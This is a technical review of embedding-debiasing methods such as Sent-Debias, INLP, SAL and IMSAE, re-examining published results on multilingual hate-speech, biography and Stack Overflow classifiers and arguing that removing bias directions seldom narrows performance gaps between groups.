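English is the only language in which SentBias still works as a classifier, so the gaps between groups in English are the best evidence of how the method affects equality of performance. The age gap almost doubled, from 5.8 points to 11.3, and the country gap grew by 1.5 points. The gender and race gaps each shrank by about 0.3 points, which is too little to mean much in a single training run.

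The increase for age is probably exaggerated, because the merged baseline has exactly the same MED for age as for gender in all five languages. One set must be a copy of the other, and the age figures look like the wrong ones. In English, FGM, PGD, the other baseline and the researchers' own method have age gaps between 0.0885 and 0.0982 and gender gaps between 0.0496 and 0.0790. The repeated value, 0.0583, is within the gender range but below the age range.

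The destructiveness scores for PGD support the same conclusion. They are consistent with the printed gender baseline of 0.0645 but imply an average age baseline of about 0.062. The average improvement for age is therefore almost unchanged after the correction, but the individual baselines, including the Portuguese one, are unknown. If the true English age gap was about 0.09, SentBias widened it by about 2 points rather than 5. Either way, SentBias has the largest English age gap of any method.

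The MUED of 0.0774 for SentBias also appears under both age and gender, so one of those may be a copy too.

### The Polish scores belong to another test set

SentBias has an accuracy of 58.25% in Polish, where a classifier that never flags a tweet should score about 86%. The other methods' Polish accuracies fit a test set of 1,638 tweets, and their F-scores imply that 233 of these are hateful. To score 58%, a classifier would have to make hundreds more mistakes than one that flags nothing, mostly by flagging harmless tweets.

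The F-scores rule this out, because no combination of right and wrong answers on the Polish test set gives all three printed scores. The scores exactly fit the Portuguese test set, with 166 of 285 tweets classified correctly (one of the 112 hateful tweets and 165 of the 173 harmless ones). Those counts give the printed macro F-score of 37.57 and class-weighted F-score of 45.26. Lin and colleagues, or their software, most likely scored a classifier on the Portuguese tweets and entered the result under Polish.

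The two rows have different scores for what seem to be the same tweets, so they must come from two classifiers or two training runs. This suggests the researchers trained SentBias separately for each language. If so, individual training is a fairer baseline than merged training. The performance loss would then be slightly larger, since individual training averages a macro F-score of 70.02 and an AUC of 0.7822.

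SentBias still scores well below merged training when Polish is left out. Over the other four languages, it averages a macro F-score of 54.2, compared with 69.2 for merged training, and an AUC of 0.57, compared with 0.76.

### A wider gap between languages than reported

Lin and colleagues report that SentBias makes performance less equal across languages, raising the MEPD from 0.0811 to 0.0997, but their macro F-scores imply a much larger increase.

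For merged training, the five scores are 85.13, 65.17, 71.58, 64.40 and 54.79, with an average of 68.21. Their distances from the average are 16.92, 3.04, 3.37, 3.81 and 13.42, which add up to 40.56 points, or 0.4056. The published formula asks for this sum, but the printed value is 0.0811, which is the sum divided by five. FGM and PGD follow the same pattern. SentBias does not:

| Method | Sum of distances | Average distance | Printed MEPD |
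| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merged training | 0.4056 | 0.0811 | 0.0811 |
| FGM | 0.3544 | 0.0709 | 0.0709 |
| PGD | 0.3237 | 0.0647 | 0.0647 |
| SentBias | 0.7275 | 0.1455 | 0.0997 |

The MEPD for SentBias is 0.1455 when calculated in the same way as the others. This is 79% higher than for merged training, not 23%. Without the unreliable Polish row, the MEPD rises from 0.092 to 0.165, an increase of about 80%.

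The source of the printed 0.0997 is unclear. The average distance using accuracies instead of macro F-scores is 0.1003, which is close but not equal.

Most of the increase comes from the collapse outside English, and the small improvement in English adds to it. This classifier would leave up nearly all hate speech in Spanish but flag about four-fifths of it in English. The Spanish result counts as an improvement in the average MED because the classifier fails both groups of authors about equally, which is a case of levelling down.

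### One classifier, scored four times

Lin and colleagues present a separate table for each attribute they debias. Removing an age direction and removing a gender direction should produce different classifiers, but SentBias has the same accuracy, F-scores and AUC in all four tables. The same is true of FGM and PGD. Only the researchers' own method has different scores for each attribute.

The destructiveness scores confirm that these are not just copied performance columns. When SentBias supposedly debiases for age, the other three attributes change as follows, using the average MED in each attribute's own table:

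gender: 0.0286 − 0.0645 = −0.0359

race: 0.0300 − 0.0278 = +0.0022

country: 0.0266 − 0.0562 = −0.0296

Counting only the increase gives 0.0022 / 3 = 0.0007, which is the printed score. The scores for the other attributes also match. The "gender-debiased" and "age-debiased" classifiers therefore have the same gender gap, which makes sense only if they are the same classifier.

(The published formula for destructiveness contains another slip. It takes the minimum of each change and zero, which would keep the decreases and discard the increases. For age, that gives −0.0218. The printed results require the maximum.)

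The researchers do not specify which direction they removed from this one classifier. Liang and colleagues supplied word lists only for gender and religion, and Lin and colleagues describe no lists for age, race or country, so the direction was most likely gender. If so, the tables contain no test of removing an age, race or country direction, and the smaller gaps for age and country come from a classifier that flags very little.

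This also makes the finding that SentBias is the least destructive method much less informative. A classifier with hardly any false positives outside English will have small gaps for nearly every attribute, regardless of which one it was meant to debias.

The English AUC for SentBias, 0.8983, is also doubtful because it has the same digits as the class-weighted F-score, 89.83. The match may be a coincidence, but a copying error would explain why AUC fell in English while accuracy and both F-scores rose.

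### Did the subtraction cause the collapse?

Lin and colleagues do not report results for the SentBias classifier without the subtraction, keeping the encoder and training the same. They also don't describe the encoder, the swapped sentences or the number of directions they used. What follows is therefore inference.

The English results make it unlikely that the subtraction caused the collapse. If the researchers estimated the directions from English sentences, subtracting them should have affected English at least as much as other languages. Performance did collapse in English when Elsafoury and colleagues applied Sent-Debias after fine-tuning, but here it collapsed in every language except English. English word lists could easily prevent the method from removing gender information from Spanish, but that alone would not explain why the classifier stopped recognizing hate speech. When Reusens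 and colleagues subtracted English directions from mBERT, its stereotype scores in other languages changed only moderately.

The encoder is a more likely cause. Liang and colleagues used the English version of BERT, and their code comes with instructions for three English tasks. The researchers behind the 2023 study give the comparison method's full name as "SENT-DEBIAS BERT" and mention mBERT only as the basis of their own framework and its baselines. If they ran the original code with its English encoder, SentBias would have had an advantage in English and a serious disadvantage in the other languages. That matches the results, including SentBias's English accuracy, which was the highest in the study.

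The use of an English encoder probably explains only part of the result. Even a model that has seen little Spanish can learn from labelled examples that certain words often appear in hateful tweets, so it should do somewhat better than chance. An AUC of 0.49 suggests that training on the other languages also failed, or that the researchers tested a classifier on languages it had not been trained on. The Polish row makes at least one mix-up of this kind likely.

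The tweets themselves do not explain the poor results. *Easy Adaptation to Mitigate Gender Bias in Multilingual Text Classification* (Huang, 2022) used the same corpus without Polish and averaged three training runs. Its BERT model without debiasing reached an AUC of 0.738 in Spanish, 0.703 in Italian and 0.796 in Portuguese.

Huang also tried masking gendered words in the tweets, using a multilingual dictionary to translate the English word list. Masking is a cruder way to hide gender than subtracting a direction, but the AUC stayed between 0.71 and 0.82 in the three languages. Fairness did not reliably improve. Huang's measure adds the gap in false negative rates between male and female authors to the gap in false positive rates. It fell from 15.6 points to 14.9 in Spanish but rose from 12.9 to 23.2 in Italian and from 19.9 to 26.4 in Portuguese.

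A method that used the tweet writers' gender during training did better. Huang gave the classifier a general set of features and an extra set for each gender, so that it could store patterns specific to men's or women's tweets separately. At test time it used only the general set. The combined gap was smaller than with ordinary BERT, at 10.1 points in Spanish, 12.4 in Italian and 9.0 in Portuguese, and the macro F-score was 5 to 10 points higher in each language.

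## Retests in 2025 on job biographies and on the same tweets

In 2025, Shao, Ziser and colleagues tested Sent-Debias as a comparison method in *Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure* on three tasks: predicting people's occupations from biographies, detecting hate speech in the tweets that Lin and colleagues had used, and predicting whether readers found a post helpful. For each task they report accuracy and the gap in true positive rate (TPR) between groups, which directly measures equality of performance. Sent-Debias rarely changed either by much.

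The researchers took the embedding from the last layer of a language model, subtracted the bias directions, and gave the result to a classifier. They describe no fine-tuning of the language models. Meade and colleagues suspected that the models in their own tests had relearned what the subtraction removed, but that could not have happened here if the models were not fine-tuned.

### Biographies in three languages

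The biographies come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. De-Arteaga and colleagues collected the English ones by searching for sentences of the form "NAME is an OCCUPATION-TITLE", and Jieyu Zhao and colleagues added French, Spanish and German ones in 2020. Each biography has labels for the person's occupation and gender. The English test set has 98,379 biographies across 28 occupations, and the French one has 16,478 across 27.

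This dataset should suit Sent-Debias, because the gendered words in a biography usually refer to the person being classified.

The paper's main table covers mBERT and two open-weight text generators, LLaMA-3.1-8B from Meta and Mistral-7B-Instruct from Mistral. The researchers learned the gender directions in English and subtracted them from the embeddings in all three languages. Accuracy is in per cent and the TPR gap in points.

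| Model and language | Accuracy | TPR gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| mBERT, English | 80.5 → 80.3 | 15.4 → 15.3 |
| mBERT, German | 77.7 → 77.6 | 27.6 → 25.2 |
| mBERT, French | 72.7 → 72.8 | 22.8 → 22.3 |
| LLaMA-3.1, English | 81.1 → 80.6 | 13.7 → 13.3 |
| LLaMA-3.1, German | 79.8 → 79.6 | 26.8 → 27.0 |
| LLaMA-3.1, French | 72.5 → 72.4 | 25.0 → 26.0 |
| Mistral, English | 80.5 → 80.2 | 14.0 → 13.8 |
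| Mistral, German | 77.3 → 77.1 | 23.3 → 23.2 |
| Mistral, French | 71.6 → 71.4 | 23.1 → 21.0 |

On average, accuracy fell by 0.2 points and the gap narrowed by 0.5 points, from 21.3 to 20.8. The gap narrowed in seven of the nine cases, but nearly all of the average improvement comes from two of them, mBERT in German and Mistral in French, because the other seven changes almost cancel out.

The appendix adds five more LLaMA and Mistral models. Across all eight models, English directions narrowed the gap in 15 of 24 cases, widened it in six and left it the same in three, for an average reduction of 0.2 points. For the five added models alone, the average reduction was under 0.1 points.

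Learning the directions in the same language as the biographies sometimes narrowed the gap and sometimes widened it. French directions lowered the French gap of one Mistral model from 23.7 to 19.1 points, a slightly larger drop than any rival method achieved for that model and language. German directions raised the German gap of another Mistral model from 26.6 to 32.4 points. The paper does not report how much the gaps vary between training runs, so it is hard to know how many of these changes are real. The English results should be the most reliable because the English test set is so large. With English directions, none of the eight English gaps moved by more than 0.7 points.

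Sent-Debias had outperformed four other methods when Reusens and colleagues tested mBERT on CrowS-Pairs, but on biographies it left mBERT's English TPR gap almost unchanged.

### Erasure methods that use group labels

Shao and colleagues compared Sent-Debias with three other methods that subtract directions. Sent-Debias normally learns its directions from swapped words, while the other three learn theirs from labelled examples, such as embeddings of biographies paired with each person's gender.

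The oldest is INLP (iterative nullspace projection), which Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020. It trains a linear classifier to predict the group from the embedding, then removes the direction defined by the classifier's weights from every embedding. It repeats both steps with a new classifier trained on the changed embeddings. The aim is that a linear classifier can no longer predict the group.

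SAL (spectral attribute removal) needs no such classifier. It multiplies each embedding by the person's group label and adds up the results to measure how strongly each part of the embedding varies with the label. It then removes the directions that vary most strongly with the label. Shao, Ziser and Cohen published the method in 2023. The University of Edinburgh's *Erasure of Information from Neural Representations* page gives automated hiring as a reason to stop classifiers from using gender to predict professions.

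With two groups of equal size, labelled +1 and −1, SAL's direction is the difference between the two average embeddings. If the women's biographies average (2, 3) and the men's average (2, 1), the difference is (0, 2), so SAL removes the second number. The printed equation for Sent-Debias would cancel out this difference before the direction is computed.

IMSAE, the researchers' new method, repeats SAL for different sets of languages. Suppose the average difference between women and men is (1, 1) in English and (1, −1) in French. Pooling equal amounts of data from both languages gives the direction (1, 0). Subtracting it still leaves a difference of (0, 1) in English and (0, −1) in French, so a classifier can still tell women from men in either language. IMSAE first removes the pooled direction, then looks for a remaining direction in each language separately. (In this example that would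 leave nothing of the embedding at all, but mBERT's embeddings have 768 numbers.)

The next table gives the average change for mBERT, LLaMA-3.1 and Mistral-7B-Instruct on the biographies, calculated from the individual scores. Sent-Debias, INLP and SAL learned their directions in the language they were tested on, while IMSAE used all three languages.

| Method | Change in accuracy | Change in TPR gap |
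| --- | --- | --- |
| Sent-Debias | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| INLP | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| SAL | −0.7 | −2.6 |
| IMSAE | −0.7 | −2.4 |

SAL and IMSAE did better than Sent-Debias, but even SAL removed only about an eighth of the gap on average. Its effect also varied widely. SAL reduced LLaMA-3.1's French gap from 25.0 to 19.3 points but left Mistral's German gap at 23.3.

SAL's advantage over Sent-Debias is smaller when every method has to learn its bias directions from English. SAL then narrowed the gap by 1.1 points on average, and Sent-Debias by 0.5. For Mistral, both methods narrowed it by 0.8 points, but SAL lowered English accuracy by 2.7 points and Sent-Debias by 0.3. The researchers describe SAL as better at reducing bias in the larger models, but most of its advantage with English directions comes from mBERT.

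They also report that adding other languages through IMSAE improved on SAL for two of the three models, but the published scores show an improvement only for mBERT, where the average reduction rose from 1.9 to 2.4 points. For LLaMA-3.1 it fell from 3.9 to 2.9 points, and for Mistral it was about 2 points with both methods.

### The tweets again, without the collapse

For the tweets, the paper reports Sent-Debias results only for age. The results for gender, race and country are in the researchers' online repository. The paper does not explain how the researchers found an age direction. No word swap turns a younger person's tweet into an older person's, so they probably used labels giving each tweet writer's age. If so, this is a variant of Sent-Debias that uses more information about the groups than the original method does.

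These are the results for mBERT when the researchers learned the age direction in the same language as the test tweets:

| Language | Accuracy | TPR gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 86.7 → 87.0 | 9.1 → 10.0 |
| Spanish | 63.7 → 65.1 | 12.9 → 14.7 |
| Italian | 68.2 → 68.4 | 3.6 → 4.5 |
| Polish | 91.3 → 91.1 | 8.8 → 8.1 |
| Portuguese | 61.3 → 62.6 | 17.6 → 19.8 |

The classifier became slightly more accurate in four languages, and the gap between younger and older authors widened in the same four. The changes outside English involve few tweets. The Portuguese test set has 163, so the increase in accuracy there is two more tweets classified correctly.

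On the English data, which has more than 8,000 test tweets, subtracting an English age direction raised accuracy in all eight models, by 0.1 to 0.7 points, but widened the age gap in seven of them. The average increase in the gap was 0.8 points, which is small but in the wrong direction for a method meant to make classifiers fairer.

Directions learned in other languages made no consistent difference either. Across all 25 combinations of source and test language, mBERT's gap narrowed in eight, widened in ten and stayed the same in seven.

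In the 2023 results from the same corpus, tweet classification with SentBias was no better than chance outside English. Accuracy did not fall to chance in the 2025 retest, even when the researchers applied English bias directions to other languages. It went from 63.7% to 63.9% in Spanish, from 68.2% to 67.9% in Italian and from 61.3% to 60.7% in Portuguese, a difference of one tweet in the Portuguese case.

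Accuracy alone might not reveal a collapse, because a program that never flagged anything would have been about as accurate in these three languages on the 2023 test sets.

The TPR gaps are better evidence. SentBias flagged only six of the 288 hateful Spanish tweets, so if the two groups were equal in size, the largest possible gap would have been about 4 points. The Spanish classifier in the 2025 test had a gap of 14.7 points after debiasing, so it must have flagged far more hateful tweets than SentBias did.

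This is further evidence that the encoder, the training or the scoring caused the 2023 collapse, rather than the subtraction. If removing a direction were enough to ruin a multilingual hate speech classifier, these tests should have shown some sign of it. The comparison is not conclusive, because the 2025 study used a different selection of tweets and may have found its directions in a different way.

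### IMSAE's successes and failures on the tweets

IMSAE changed the gaps much more than Sent-Debias did. These are mBERT's age gaps, again with directions learned in the test language for every method except IMSAE, which used all five languages:

| Language | Before | Sent-Debias | INLP | SAL | IMSAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 9.1 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.1 |
| Spanish | 12.9 | 14.7 | 13.9 | 12.4 | 6.6 |
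| Italian | 3.6 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Polish | 8.8 | 8.1 | 7.5 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| Portuguese | 17.6 | 19.8 | 19.6 | 19.1 | 13.8 |

IMSAE narrowed the gap in every language, and accuracy never fell by more than 0.9 points. Across age, gender, race and country, it narrowed 15 of the 18 mBERT gaps in the main table.

Some of these results look too good. IMSAE's English gaps are 0.1 points for age, gender and country and 0.0 for race. The English test set contains roughly 3,000 hateful tweets, so even a classifier that treated both groups identically would usually show a gap of about one point by chance. Four gaps this small are very unlikely, and the paper does not explain them. In Polish, the age, gender and race gaps all fell to 0.0. The classifier may have flagged no tweets as hateful, which would fit the reported accuracies of 88% to 91% because hate speech is rare in the Polish data.

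Three gaps widened, most of all the one for race in Portuguese, which rose from 1.0 to 12.3 points. The two groups wrote 86 and 77 of the test tweets. If about 39% of these are hateful, as in the 2023 test set, each group has only about 30 hateful tweets, and three or four tweets could account for the increase. The same caution applies to IMSAE's improvements in the smaller test sets.

IMSAE's results are less favourable on the larger language models. Across seven LLaMA and Mistral models and five languages, it narrowed the age gap in 19 cases, widened it in 15 and left one unchanged. The Spanish gap for Mistral-7B-Instruct rose from 7.2 to 20.2 points, and the Portuguese gap for LLaMA-3.2-3B rose from 8.9 to 20.0. Yet the caption of the results table describes IMSAE as "consistently" stronger than the alternatives.

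### When the group and the answer overlap

The third task uses posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in English, Portuguese and Russian. The classifier predicts whether a post is helpful. Shao and colleagues count a post as helpful if it has at least four upvotes and as unhelpful if it has none. The groups are authors in the top 1% by reputation and authors in the bottom 98%.

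Upvotes are also a major source of reputation on the site, so authors with many upvoted posts end up in the high-reputation group. As a result, the information that predicts whether a post is helpful also predicts whether its author has a high reputation. The researchers point out that this overlap makes it hard to remove information about reputation without losing information the classifier needs.

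This table averages the results over three languages and the same three models as before:

| Method | Accuracy | TPR gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No debiasing | 73.1 | 15.6 |
| Sent-Debias | 72.4 | 15.4 |
| INLP | 72.5 | 14.9 |
| SAL | 62.3 | 5.1 |
| IMSAE | 62.2 | 5.1 |

SAL and IMSAE removed two-thirds of the gap but lowered accuracy by about 11 points. In the most extreme case, mBERT in Portuguese, IMSAE reduced the gap from 16.2 points to 0.6, but accuracy fell from 78.3% to 58.5%, nearly doubling the classifier's errors. Much of this improvement in equality is levelling down. *Erasure of Unaligned Attributes from Neural Representations* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2023), by three of the same researchers, had already discussed this limitation for cases where the main task and the information to be erased are strongly entangled.

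Sent-Debias avoided most of the damage because it changed so little. Its largest loss among these nine combinations was 2.9 points, for mBERT in English, where the gap grew from 10.7 points to 11.7. As with age, no list of words would turn a low-reputation author's post into a high-reputation author's, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers found the direction.

SAL had almost no effect on this task when it learned its direction in a different language from the test posts. IMSAE had mixed results without the target language. For mBERT, it reduced the English gap from 10.7 points to 1.4 and the Portuguese gap from 16.2 to 1.7, but accuracy fell by 4.2 points in English and 19.7 in Portuguese. In Russian, the gap barely changed, from 18.0 points to 17.9, and accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. The large drops in accuracy occurred where the methods removed reputation.

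### Removing directions inside larger models

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) tests removing demographic directions inside a language model while it makes hiring decisions. Adding realistic details to the prompt, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, produced differences of up to 12% in interview rates between racial or gender groups. The researchers found race and gender directions using a simple synthetic dataset, then applied affine concept editing, which sets the component along a direction to a fixed neutral value instead of zero. The differences usually fell below 1% and always below 2.5%, while the models performed nearly as well as before. This is a much larger effect than Sent-Debias had on the biographies. One reason may be that nobody trains a new classifier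 after the edit, so none can learn to use the remaining clues. But interview rates measure demographic parity, not equality of performance. The technique also requires access to the model's weights. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) notes that prompt instructions are one of the few options employers have with closed models such as Claude and GPT-4o.

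## Why removing a direction need not equalise performance

Sent-Debias often improved stereotype scores, but its effects on performance gaps were small and inconsistent. Anyone who expects it to close those gaps has to assume that the bias subspace contains the encoder's information about the group, that the classifier uses this information, that using it causes the gap, and that removing the information helps the worse-off group without harming anyone. Each assumption can fail even if the others hold.

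### What the subtraction leaves behind

Kenneweg and colleagues tested how much gender stereotyping survives debiasing in *Debiasing Sentence Embedders through Contrastive Word Pairs*. They put occupation names into neutral sentences and trained two small networks to predict, from the embeddings, how stereotypically male or female each occupation is. One was a single neuron, which can find only linear patterns, where the stereotype rating rises or falls along one direction. The other had three layers of 20 neurons and could also find non-linear patterns.

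They report the networks' mean squared error. Always predicting the average rating gives an error of 0.0197, so a network with an error of 0.0047 accounted for 1 − 0.0047/0.0197 = 76% of the variation in the ratings. The table gives these percentages before and after Sent-Debias.

| Encoder | Linear network | Non-linear network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, pretrained | 76% → 77% | 91% → 90% |
| BERT, fine-tuned on CoLA | 66% → 64% | 84% → 87% |
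| BERT, fine-tuned on SST-2 | 76% → 76% | 87% → 87% |
| BERT, fine-tuned on QNLI | 48% → 45% | 64% → 75% |

Sent-Debias removed almost no information that either network used to predict the ratings. For the fine-tuned encoders, every change is smaller than the variation between the five training runs. Evidently, directions other than the ones PCA found predict the ratings just as well. INLP, which selects predictive directions, cut the linear network's share on pretrained BERT to 20% but left the non-linear network's at 89%.

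The test may overestimate how much gender information remains. A network could predict the rating for "nurse" from the word's similarity to other caring jobs, and debiasing should not remove information about what nurses do.

Non-linear information is hard to remove by subtraction. Suppose two numbers remain in the embedding after debiasing. Women's texts have the values (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and men's have (1, −1) or (−1, 1), with each pair equally common within its group. Both groups average (0, 0), so no weighted sum of the two numbers is higher for one group on average. But the product of the two numbers is 1 for every woman's text and −1 for every man's, and a small network can learn to calculate this product.

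*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) applied LEACE to embeddings of face images. LEACE removes linear information about an attribute by making the groups' average embeddings equal. Afterwards, a linear classifier could barely detect the erased attribute (AUC 0.538 to 0.554), but a small neural network could still detect it with an AUC of 0.863 to 0.903. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, describe non-linear erasure as largely an open problem.

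How much this matters depends on what comes after the subtraction. Liang and colleagues put a single linear layer on top of BERT's debiased embeddings, and that layer cannot multiply its inputs together. A deeper classifier can, and so can an encoder fine-tuned after debiasing.

### When debiasing makes gender clearer

Partial removal can even make a classifier less fair. In *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019) trained neural networks with GloVe word embeddings to predict occupations from the English biographies. They then trained a second classifier to predict gender from each network's final sentence representation. The TPR gap below is in points, averaged over 28 occupations.

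| Word embeddings | Occupation accuracy | TPR gap | Gender accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 81.8% | 9.1 | 86% |
| Gendered words deleted | 80.4% | 7.0 | 68% |
| Hard-Debias | 80.7% | 11.9 | 88% |
| Hard-Debias, with every word neutralized | 81.7% | 6.9 | 66% |
| Subtraction from every word, no equalizing | 81.5% | 10.3 | |
| Equalizing only | 81.7% | 8.0 | |

Ordinary Hard-Debias widened the gap by almost a third. About 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, and in the original embeddings their small, irregular gender components partly mask "he" and "she". Hard-Debias removes these components but leaves the gendered words unchanged, which makes the person's gender easier to detect.

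Sent-Debias also applies its subtraction to gendered sentences, so it avoids this problem. Its closest equivalent in the table is subtraction from every word without equalizing, which also widened the gap, from 9.1 points to 10.3. Prost and colleagues suspect that subtraction alone doesn't deal properly with explicit gender words. The vectors for "he" and "she" still differ in other directions until equalizing makes them identical, and Sent-Debias doesn't equalize. The comparison is suggestive at most, because the table's results are for word embeddings and the paper doesn't report variation between training runs.

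The same experiment gives some support to the assumptions that a classifier uses gender and that this contributes to the gap. In the four rows that include a gender accuracy, the more accurately the second classifier predicted gender, the wider the gap. Yet deleting the gendered words closed only 2.1 points of the 9.1-point gap. The rest must come from subtler clues to gender or from causes unrelated to gender information, such as too few training examples.

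### Hiding the group is neither necessary nor enough

Shen and colleagues compared eight ways of training classifiers, including one without debiasing, on two tasks. One task was to predict occupations from biographies. The other was to classify tweets as happy or sad, with the tweets grouped by dialect (African American English or Standard American English). In the training data, 80% of the African American English tweets were happy and 80% of the others were sad, so a classifier could use dialect as a shortcut. The test data had no such imbalance.

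The table shows four of the eight. The researchers measured leakage with a neural network, and the TPR gap is in points.

| Method | Leakage, tweets | TPR gap, tweets | Leakage, biographies | TPR gap, biographies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No debiasing | 87.9% | 38.8 | 98.0% | 14.9 |
| INLP | 86.7% | 14.4 | 97.6% | 11.4 |
| Gate | 100% | 9.9 | 100% | 9.6 |
| Contrastive training | 54.2% | 11.9 | 76.3% | 15.7 |

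Gate gives the classifier each person's group and balances the training data so that the classifier doesn't use the group as a shortcut. It doesn't hide group information, yet it had one of the smallest performance gaps on both tasks. Contrastive training trains the encoder to mix the two groups' embeddings. It hid dialect almost completely on tweets and narrowed the gap by more than two-thirds. On biographies, it hid gender better than any other method, but the gap grew slightly.

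Across all the methods, the correlation between hiding the group and equal performance was 0.072 for tweets and −0.222 for biographies. These figures depend on the choice of methods, and the researchers included Gate because they expected it to combine high leakage with small gaps. The results for individual methods are more informative. INLP, for example, narrowed both gaps considerably even though a neural network could still identify the group almost as well as before.

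Hiding the group can also make performance less equal when one group has a higher rate of hateful posts. Suppose 20 of 100 posts by younger authors are hateful, and 40 of 100 by older authors. If the embeddings contain no information about age, the classifier must flag the same share of each group's posts, say 30%. At best, it flags all 20 hateful posts by younger authors and 10 of their harmless ones, but only 30 of the 40 hateful posts by older authors. The true positive rates are then 100% for younger authors and 75% for older authors.

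In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) make this argument in general form. If two groups' embeddings have the same distribution, the groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their shares of positive cases. In the example, that difference is 20 percentage points, and the classifier's error rates add up to the same amount because it makes 10 mistakes per 100 posts in each group.

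The experiments used five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks, with half the positive examples from one group deleted to make the groups' shares of positives more unequal. Hiding the group widened the gap in error rates on four of the seven and narrowed it on three. The largest change was on the Dutch dataset, where the AUC for predicting a person's group fell from 0.77 to 0.52, but the gap in error rates rose from 5 points to 31 and the AUC on the actual task fell from 0.90 to 0.71. Hiding the group only among people with the same correct answer gave a gap of 3 points and a task AUC of 0.89. That requires the group and the correct answer for the training examples, and Sent-Debias uses neither.

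This objection applies less to Sent-Debias than to methods that try to hide the group completely. Sent-Debias could give a sentence and its swapped version the same embedding and still let the classifier flag more posts from a group that writes more hate speech. Parikh and colleagues likewise distinguish between a model whose output stays the same when only the group changes and a representation that carries no information about the group.

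### Words about northerners, written by southerners

Association bias concerns words about a group, while performance gaps often appear on texts written by that group. Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, use an invented population to show that the two can be unrelated.

The population has four groups, from the north, east, west and south. Each group uses four words equally often: a positive word, a neutral word, a negative word, and the name of one other group, which it uses as a complaint. Southerners complain with "northern", northerners with "eastern", and so on in a cycle. A classifier trained on these data learns to treat "northern" as negative, which is an association bias against northerners.

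Now suppose someone debiases "northern" so that it no longer indicates any sentiment. Northerners gain nothing, because they never use the word. Southerners lose, because the classifier no longer has evidence about a quarter of what they write. (With these exact numbers it might still guess correctly, because half of all the texts are negative. If the three labels were equally common, it would have to pick one at random.)

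Cabello and colleagues argue that debiasing a word helps the group it names only if members of that group use the word more often than other people do, or use it differently. They call this condition the In-Group Affinity Assumption and cite research suggesting that it is often false. In one study, the names of male pop stars were among the best clues that a Chinese social media user was a young woman. In another, Democrats on Twitter mentioned Trump and the Republican Party more often than Republicans did.

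They make an exception for slurs that a group has reclaimed, since members use these words differently from outsiders. Even then, they expect debiasing to do little for the group's own texts, because the model has mostly learned how everyone else uses these words. They also think slurs are too rare to explain the widespread performance gaps researchers find.

The study compared 13 language models to see whether bias and performance are related in practice. It used three tests to measure how strongly each model associated "he" and "she" with occupations. It measured equality of performance by checking how often a model's first guess for a missing word matched the word that men or women had chosen. RoBERTa's base version had one of the larger association scores on one test (−2.32, where zero means no bias), but its match rates for men and women differed by only 0.14 points. The large version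 of BERT that ignores capital letters scored 0.20 on the same test and had a gap of 0.91 points.

The paper gives only the sign of each correlation, but the published scores are enough to calculate the size. The correlations between the absolute values of the association scores and those of the gaps are −0.04, 0.19 and −0.03 for the three tests. With 13 models, a correlation must exceed about 0.55 to be statistically significant.

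This is weaker evidence than the thought experiment. All the gaps are under two points, so there is little variation for association bias to explain. The models also differ in size, training data and design, and any of these could hide a relationship. A better test would change the association bias of a single model and measure the gap before and after, as Elsafoury and colleagues did with toxic comments.

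The thought experiment fits the Sent-Debias tests on tweets that Lin and colleagues grouped by author, but it hardly applies to the tests on biographies, where the gendered words match the groups. Yet Sent-Debias barely narrowed the gap on biographies either, so the mismatch between words and authors can't be the whole explanation.

### A smaller gap that helps nobody

A classifier that never flags anything has no performance gaps between groups, but it also finds no hate speech. With SentBias, the classifier came close to flagging nothing in languages other than English.

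Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, use "levelling down" to mean making a system more equal by making it worse for the better-off group, or for everyone, without helping the worse-off group. Their main example is a cancer screening system that misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. Developers can flag more of the uncertain cases among Black patients, which catches more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. If a gap remains, they can close it by flagging fewer white patients, but then some white patients miss follow-up they need and no Black patient benefits.

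Many fairness methods lower one group's performance as a side effect of how developers choose between models. Equal true positive rates can mean 90% for both groups or 10% for both, so developers add a second goal, usually high accuracy. Changing the decisions the classifier is least sure about meets both goals with the least loss of accuracy, but it raises one group's rate and lowers the other's. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for every group instead, for example by requiring the system to find at least a given share of the cancers in each.

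Sent-Debias has no equality target, so it doesn't deliberately trade performance for a smaller gap between groups. But general damage to a classifier can also narrow the gap. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of the hateful posts by one group and 70% of those by another, and then a quarter of its decisions become coin flips. The rates fall to 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 50 = 80% and 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 50 = 65%. A table that lists only the gap would show a 25% improvement, from 20 points to 15, even though the classifier does worse on both groups.

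Zhu, Stureborg and Fain (2023), in *Do Not Harm Protected Groups in Debiasing Language Representation Models*, propose a test for debiasing methods. To pass, a method must substantially shrink the performance gap between two groups without making the group that scored lower before debiasing do worse. A stricter version also requires that the other group do no worse.

They applied the test to the English biographies, using the true positive rate as the score. The gap below combines the gaps for 28 professions and gives larger gaps extra weight, so it is much wider than the difference between the two average rates.

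| Method | TPR gap | TPR, women | TPR, men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No debiasing | 15.7 | 80.6% | 78.7% |
| Equal opportunity constraint | 12.0 | 73.4% | 71.4% |
| INLP | 12.1 | 78.9% | 76.8% |
| Swapped gender words in training data | 14.2 | 80.6% | 78.5% |
| Separate classifiers for men and women | 15.6 | 80.6% | 78.7% |

The two methods that narrowed the gap most also lowered the rates for both women and men. None of the four methods passed the test in more than half of the professions.

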